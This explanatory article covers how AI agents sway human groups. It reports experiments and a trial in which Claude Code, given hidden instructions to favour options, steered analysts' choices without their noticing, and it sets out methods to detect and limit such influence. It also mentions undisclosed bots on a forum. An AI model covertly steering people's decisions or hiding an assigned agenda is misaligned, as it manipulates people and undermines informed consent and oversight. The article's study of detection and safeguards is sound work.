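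In the tangram game, adding agents also changed the kind of influence they had. Agents influenced ideas less than words in the groups with three and eight agents, but their influence on ideas was 1.24 times their influence on words with 12 agents and 1.27 times with 18. Agreement fell and then rose again as the number of agents increased. There was only one group at each number, so these patterns could be due to chance.

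None of the experiments with people varied how similar the agents were. Chen and colleagues measured similarity and found that the agents' first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. Bin Tareaf reports that populations made up of one model formed conventions two to 28 times as fast as the classic simulated naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. The agents in that simulation also follow a different rule, so similarity may explain only part of the difference in speed.

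The sticklebacks treated two replicas with one controller as independent sources of information. To test whether people do the same, researchers could compare how much a group is influenced by eight copies of one model and by eight different models that are equally persistent.

### How balanced the group is

An agent needs less influence to change an outcome when the group is closely divided. Suppose an agent votes alongside 20 people and breaks the tie if they split ten against ten. If each person is equally likely to choose either side, they tie 18 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance of choosing one particular side, the same agent has a tie to break only 3 percent of the time.

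The cockroach robots influenced the group before most of it had settled, and when it had only a small preference between the two shelters. The 2007 experiment did not vary the size of that preference. In the naming game model, the critical mass rises steeply with people's attachment to the old name. An estimate from a laboratory task with evenly matched options is therefore likely to overstate an agent's influence on a group with a firm view.

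### How much members gain from agreeing

People yield more readily to a stubborn agent if they lose something by disagreeing. In the voting game, players receive 2 if their own party wins, 0.5 if the other party wins and nothing if there is deadlock. Suppose a player can secure a win for the other party by switching, while holding out would lead either to a win for the player's own party or to deadlock. The player gains by switching if the chance of that win is below 25 percent. If losing paid 1.5, the cut-off would be 75 percent. Stewart and colleagues point out that people who prefer deadlock to losing act as zealots themselves and won't switch, whatever the polls show.

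*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021) starts from a similar theory, in which pressure to conform creates the threshold that a new norm must pass.

The null result in the public goods game fits this account, because the game offered no reward for matching others. In Mutzner and colleagues' regression, people gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had given in the previous round. If the regression used the average of the other three players' contributions, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing raises that average by 33 tokens and each person's next contribution by about 5. A human player who gave everything would have had no more effect than the bot.

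The always-cooperating bots of 2020 also failed, in a game where people could see each neighbour's choice. Together, these results are fair evidence that a good example has little influence when following it requires a sacrifice. The null results from the colouring game are weaker evidence because each kind of bot had only 20 sessions.

### Whether members can leave or ignore the agent

A guppy can swim away from a robot, and a Reddit user can ignore an award. The awards did not increase posting, which may be because users could ignore the sender or because an award is a much weaker intervention than a constant partner in a game.

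The 2025 social-network experiment comes closer to testing this because participants chose whom to follow. However, those who never followed the bot still saw its entries, while on a real platform they could have blocked it.

Players in the naming, colouring and voting games could not avoid the agents without quitting. People in the public goods game could not avoid the bot either, yet it had no detectable effect, so being unable to avoid an agent is not enough to make people follow it. No experiment in the table compared the same agent in groups that could exclude it and groups that could not. Until one does, effects measured in closed groups are weak evidence of how much the same agent would influence an open community.

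## How to detect and limit an agent's influence on a group

A company that adds an agent to its teams has to measure the agent's influence itself. It cannot rely on a figure from someone else's experiment, because influence depends on the task and on whether members can ignore the agent. Counting how often the team and the agent agree is not enough, because when a team usually picks the plan its agent recommended, the agent may have persuaded the team, or both may have recognised the better plan.

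### Letting a coin choose the agent's side

An operator can separate these explanations by letting chance decide which option the agent favours. Suppose many teams must each choose between two reasonable suppliers, A and B. Before each meeting, the operator tosses a coin and tells the agent to lean towards A or B. Afterwards, the operator calculates

effect = P(choose A | leaning A) − P(choose A | leaning B),

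where each P is the share of teams that chose A under that leaning. If A's lower price leads 70 percent of teams to choose it whatever the agent recommends, both shares are 70 percent and the effect is zero. The coin has no connection with the price, the team's habits or the day's news. Apart from chance, only the agent's leaning can make the two shares differ.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in a trial for Anthropic. They gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative and asked them to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised productivity. Each analyst then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

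The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, the analysts had to decide:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent;
- whether to compare farms by adjusting their levels of productivity or by comparing changes over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
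- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

In Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent had hidden instructions to take a particular side on each decision. It also had instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Analysts chose the option their agent favoured on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, against an expected 50 percent if the agent had no influence. The effect, calculated as above, was 72 percentage points (P < 0.001), because analysts who follow the agent 86 percent of the time choose A in 86 percent of cases when the agent favours A and in 14 percent when it favours the other option. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin determined 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would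 have chosen the same option however the coin landed, and the coin happened to match that choice half the time.

The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of about 17 points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.069). The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, and a different measure or weighting could move the estimate across that threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for the four analytical decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The 82 percent is imprecise with only 50 analysts, but it suggests that an operator who randomised only the agent's final advice could miss much of its influence.

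The trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 analysts had started. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years of analysis experience or less. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides, but Cornelißen reports that an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If every team's agent has the same default preference, the operator cannot measure the effect of that preference.

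The trial tested individuals, not groups. In a group, a colleague might argue for the other option, or repeat the agent's argument and make it more convincing. To test this, an operator would assign one leaning to each group, count each group as one result, and exclude the agent's vote. If the effect were as large as 72 points, about ten groups with each leaning would usually be enough to detect it. If the leaning only moved the share choosing A from 40 to 60 percent, the operator would need roughly 95 groups with each leaning for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

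### Why asking people is not enough

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected that the agent's views had been assigned at random.

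Neither percentage measures influence by itself. There are only so many good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, so an analyst who would have chosen that measure anyway might have given the same ones. Analysts who left the agent out were not necessarily denying its influence, because people may give a reason without saying where it came from. The researchers leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The coin tosses show that the agents had a large effect, but a reader of the analysts' explanations would usually have found no sign of it.

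People can also misjudge what influenced them when no AI is involved. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed prices swayed both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

People's satisfaction is also a poor guide to an agent's influence. In a 2026 marketplace test, AI agents negotiated on people's behalf, and people whose agents used a weaker model got worse prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that these people rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model.

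### Groups without the agent, message logs and time lags

A test that randomly assigns which of two plans an agent favours misses any effect that is the same for both plans. For example, an agent may talk so much that people stop responding to each other, whichever plan it favours. Comparing groups with and without an agent can reveal such effects, provided the operator chooses at random which groups get one. If teams choose for themselves, those that adopt an agent may already be busier or more divided than the rest.

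This comparison can also miss an agent's influence. Suppose groups without an agent split evenly between A and B, and the agent pushes half of the groups it joins towards A and half towards B. Half of the groups choose A with or without the agent, so the average doesn't change even if the agent decided every outcome. An operator learns more from running both tests than from running a larger version of one.

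Message logs are easier to obtain, since most workplaces and platforms already keep them. They show who raised an option first, how much each member said and whether anyone asked about alternatives. On 77 percent of decisions in the analyst trial, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Logs can help identify discussions that deserve a closer look, but they record exposure to the agent, not its effect. A person who uses the agent's phrase may have taken it from a report that both had read, and counting shared words misses ideas that people put in their own words.

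Researchers can also test whether an agent's past messages help predict what people do next. One such measure is transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. Let x be the agent's latest choice, y a person's latest choice, and y′ that person's next choice. The transfer entropy from agent to person is

T = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y)],

where the sum covers every combination of choices. The fraction compares two predictions of the person's next choice, one that uses the agent's latest choice and one that uses only the person's own. If the agent's choice adds nothing, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and T is zero.

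Suppose the agent picks one of two options at random each round, and a person copies the agent's previous choice 75 percent of the time. T is then 0.19 bits per round, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the person always copied the agent, T would be 1 bit per round.

A common cause can produce the same value even when the agent has no influence. Suppose a newspaper publishes a favourable or an unfavourable story each day, at random. The agent reads it at once and posts a matching opinion. A person reads the story an hour later and does the same, without seeing the agent's post. The agent's post predicts the person's perfectly, so T is one bit. Adding the story to both predictions would reduce T to zero, but the operator would have to have known about the story and recorded it. Agents usually read faster than people, so they may often appear to lead when they have only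 reacted first.

Transfer entropy also misses the influence of an agent that never changes its behavior. The confederates in the naming game always made the same choice, so their choices could not improve predictions of what other players would choose next, and T is exactly zero even in the groups they converted. Short records tend to give values above zero even when there is no influence. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the order of the agent's messages and recalculating T, but a ten-minute chat with a dozen messages from the agent provides little data for this check.

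An operator can learn far more from logs by holding back a random half of the agent's messages and comparing what people write after sent and withheld messages. The day's news cannot affect which messages are withheld, so it does not bias the comparison. But earlier messages may still affect later ones, and the test measures the effect of single messages better than the effect of months with the same agent.

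### What disclosure changes

Disclosing the bots made little detectable difference in the colouring game and in the groups with tie-cutting bots, although both tests were small enough to miss a moderate effect. In other studies, however, Reddit users replied less often to an account labelled as a bot, tangram players were less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI, and bots in a 2019 prisoner's dilemma lost their advantage once their partners knew they were bots.

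In those last three cases, people could treat the agent differently from everyone else by refusing to reply to it, copy it or cooperate with it. Cutting a tie to a defector, by contrast, helped no matter who suggested it. A label therefore probably reduces an agent's influence most when that influence depends on trust and members can discount the agent without hurting themselves or others, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. Reluctance to follow an AI may also fade or reverse where agents are the majority, although the evidence comes from six tangram players.

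The analysts in the Anthropic trial knew they were working with an AI and still followed it on most decisions, but they did not know it had been assigned a side. The trial had no condition in which people mistook the agent for a human, so it cannot show how much the label reduced the agent's influence. It does show that an agent can have a lot of influence even when people know it is an AI. Telling analysts which option the agent would favour, and why, might have been more useful than the label, but nobody in the trial was told this.

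Disclosure also matters for consent, even when it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. A forum member who knows that an account is artificial can decide whether to argue with it, tell it about a personal experience or leave. The members of r/changemyview did not have that choice, and they would have been wronged even if the comments had persuaded nobody. People cannot reliably spot agents themselves. In three-person chats with disguised agents, participants labelled the agents as AI hardly more often than they did people. An employee who has to work with a teammate they know is artificial has been informed but cannot refuse, so an operator who relies on consent also has to let people opt out.

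### Limits on what agents can do

Removing the agent would remove its influence, but also its benefits. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The analyses without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. Relying on the most experienced people may not limit the agent's influence, because experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed it. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

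Operators can try to keep the agent and limit its influence instead. Few of the possible limits have had a direct test in groups with people:

| Limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Cap on the agents' share of the group | Partly tested. Experiments have varied the number of committed members or agents, but not a cap as a safeguard |
| Cap on speaking time | Not tested directly. Students felt less valued where the agent dominated more, but this is only a correlation |
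| Asking people for their view first | Proposed after the analyst trial. The trial offers indirect evidence |
| Presenting both sides | Proposed after the analyst trial. A disclosed bot has broadened the arguments in online discussions |
| Using different models | Partly tested. Mixed AI systems brought some variety to a word-guessing game, but the test did not measure influence over people |
| Trimmed averaging | Its protection follows from the mathematics and applies only to separate numerical estimates |

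No single cap on the agents' share of a group is safe in every case. The critical mass varied widely between the naming games, and in the voter model one stubborn agent is enough to win over the group if no other stubborn agent opposes it. To enforce a cap, a platform would also need to know how many accounts have the same controller.

Limiting how much an agent says might leave people more room to respond to one another. It would do less to reduce the influence of an agent that speaks first, because one short message can define the options before anyone else has formed a view.

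Cornelißen describes the researchers' proposal that agents ask for a person's own assessment before giving theirs. The trial gives some idea of how much this might help. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which was 53 points more than when it agreed (implying a rate of about 7 percent). Across all the analytical decisions, the effect of the agent's leaning was 72 points. Stating a view first may therefore reduce the agent's influence, but it would leave most of it in place.

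Even that comparison may be too hopeful, because these analysts had taken a side without being asked and so probably cared more about the decision than someone who answers a prompt. Group members could write down their views privately before anyone speaks, which would at least give the operator a record of opinions the agent had not influenced.

The agents in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the researchers suggest that an agent should give the best argument for each option. An operator can test whether this works by continuing to assign agents hidden leanings at random. If an agent presents the two sides fairly, its leaning should no longer predict what people choose. If it still does, the agent may be presenting one side more forcefully, or people may favour whichever side comes first.

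**Different models.** If many teams use the same model, its default preferences can make their conclusions agree without any team having checked another's work. Wright reports the researchers' warning that such a consensus may reflect the model and not independent judgement. Different models help only as far as they make different mistakes. If n models have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is worth about as much as

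n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With eight models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring it above 2.

### Trimmed averaging

Groups that combine numerical estimates can limit the effect of extreme ones. Suppose seven people and two agents estimate a project's cost, in thousands of dollars:

48, 49, 50, 50, 50, 51, 52, 90, 90.

The mean is 58.9, although the seven people's estimates average exactly 50. A trimmed average drops a fixed number of estimates from each end. Dropping the two highest and two lowest leaves 50, 50, 50, 51 and 52, which have a mean of 50.6.

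The rule works without anyone knowing which estimates came from agents. If it drops two from each end and there are at most two agents, the result must lie between the lowest and the highest human estimate. The agents still have a little influence, because removing their two high estimates also means removing two low human ones. The protection can fail if there are more than two agents. If a third agent replaced the person who said 52 and also entered 90, one 90 would survive the trimming and the result would be 58.2. Trimming can also discard informed estimates, such as those of two people who said 90 because they knew about a problem the others had missed.

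None of this protects a group during discussion. Suppose the agents announce their estimate of 90 before the people write theirs, and each person moves a quarter of the way towards it. Someone who would have said 50 now says 60. The seven human estimates run from 58.5 to 61.5. The rule removes both agents' estimates, but the trimmed average is still about 60.5 because the agents have already shifted the human estimates. Most discussions also end in a plan or a wording, which has no highest and lowest values to drop. Trimming is therefore most useful when members submit numbers separately before they talk.

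### What the law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context (official text, EUR-Lex). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that these duties apply whatever a system's risk class, so the EU's later dates for its high-risk rules do not postpone them.

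Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such marks may help a platform find AI-written posts, but people in a discussion learn nothing from them unless a tool reads them.

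The duties of organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, also include telling people about deepfakes and about AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The European Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. It approved their content in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

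A language-model agent that joins a workplace chat or a forum in the EU would normally fall under Article 50(1). The situation is different when a person copies a chatbot's text into a discussion under their own name, because the others are not interacting directly with the system. Simple bots that only follow rules written by people, like those in the colouring game, probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so its transparency duties may not apply to some covert experiments.

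California's law is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to deceive someone in California online about its artificial identity and the content of its messages in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A person who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under the section. The law took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), and it covers automated accounts where a person does none or almost none of the activity.

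An undisclosed bot could break this law by posing as a satisfied customer, or by posing as a voter and spreading false claims about a candidate. An agent that sways a vote in a staff meeting would not break it, because that is not an election. Accounts like those on r/changemyview would not break it either, if they argued about general opinions without trying to sell anything or influence an election. AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) shows that a bill to amend the law would have extended the definition of a bot to also cover applications, if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

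Neither Article 50 nor the California law limits how many agents may join a group, how much they may say or which side they may favour. In the Anthropic trial, Claude Code influenced most of the analysts' decisions. The analysts already knew it was an AI, so they would have learned nothing new from the kind of label these laws require.
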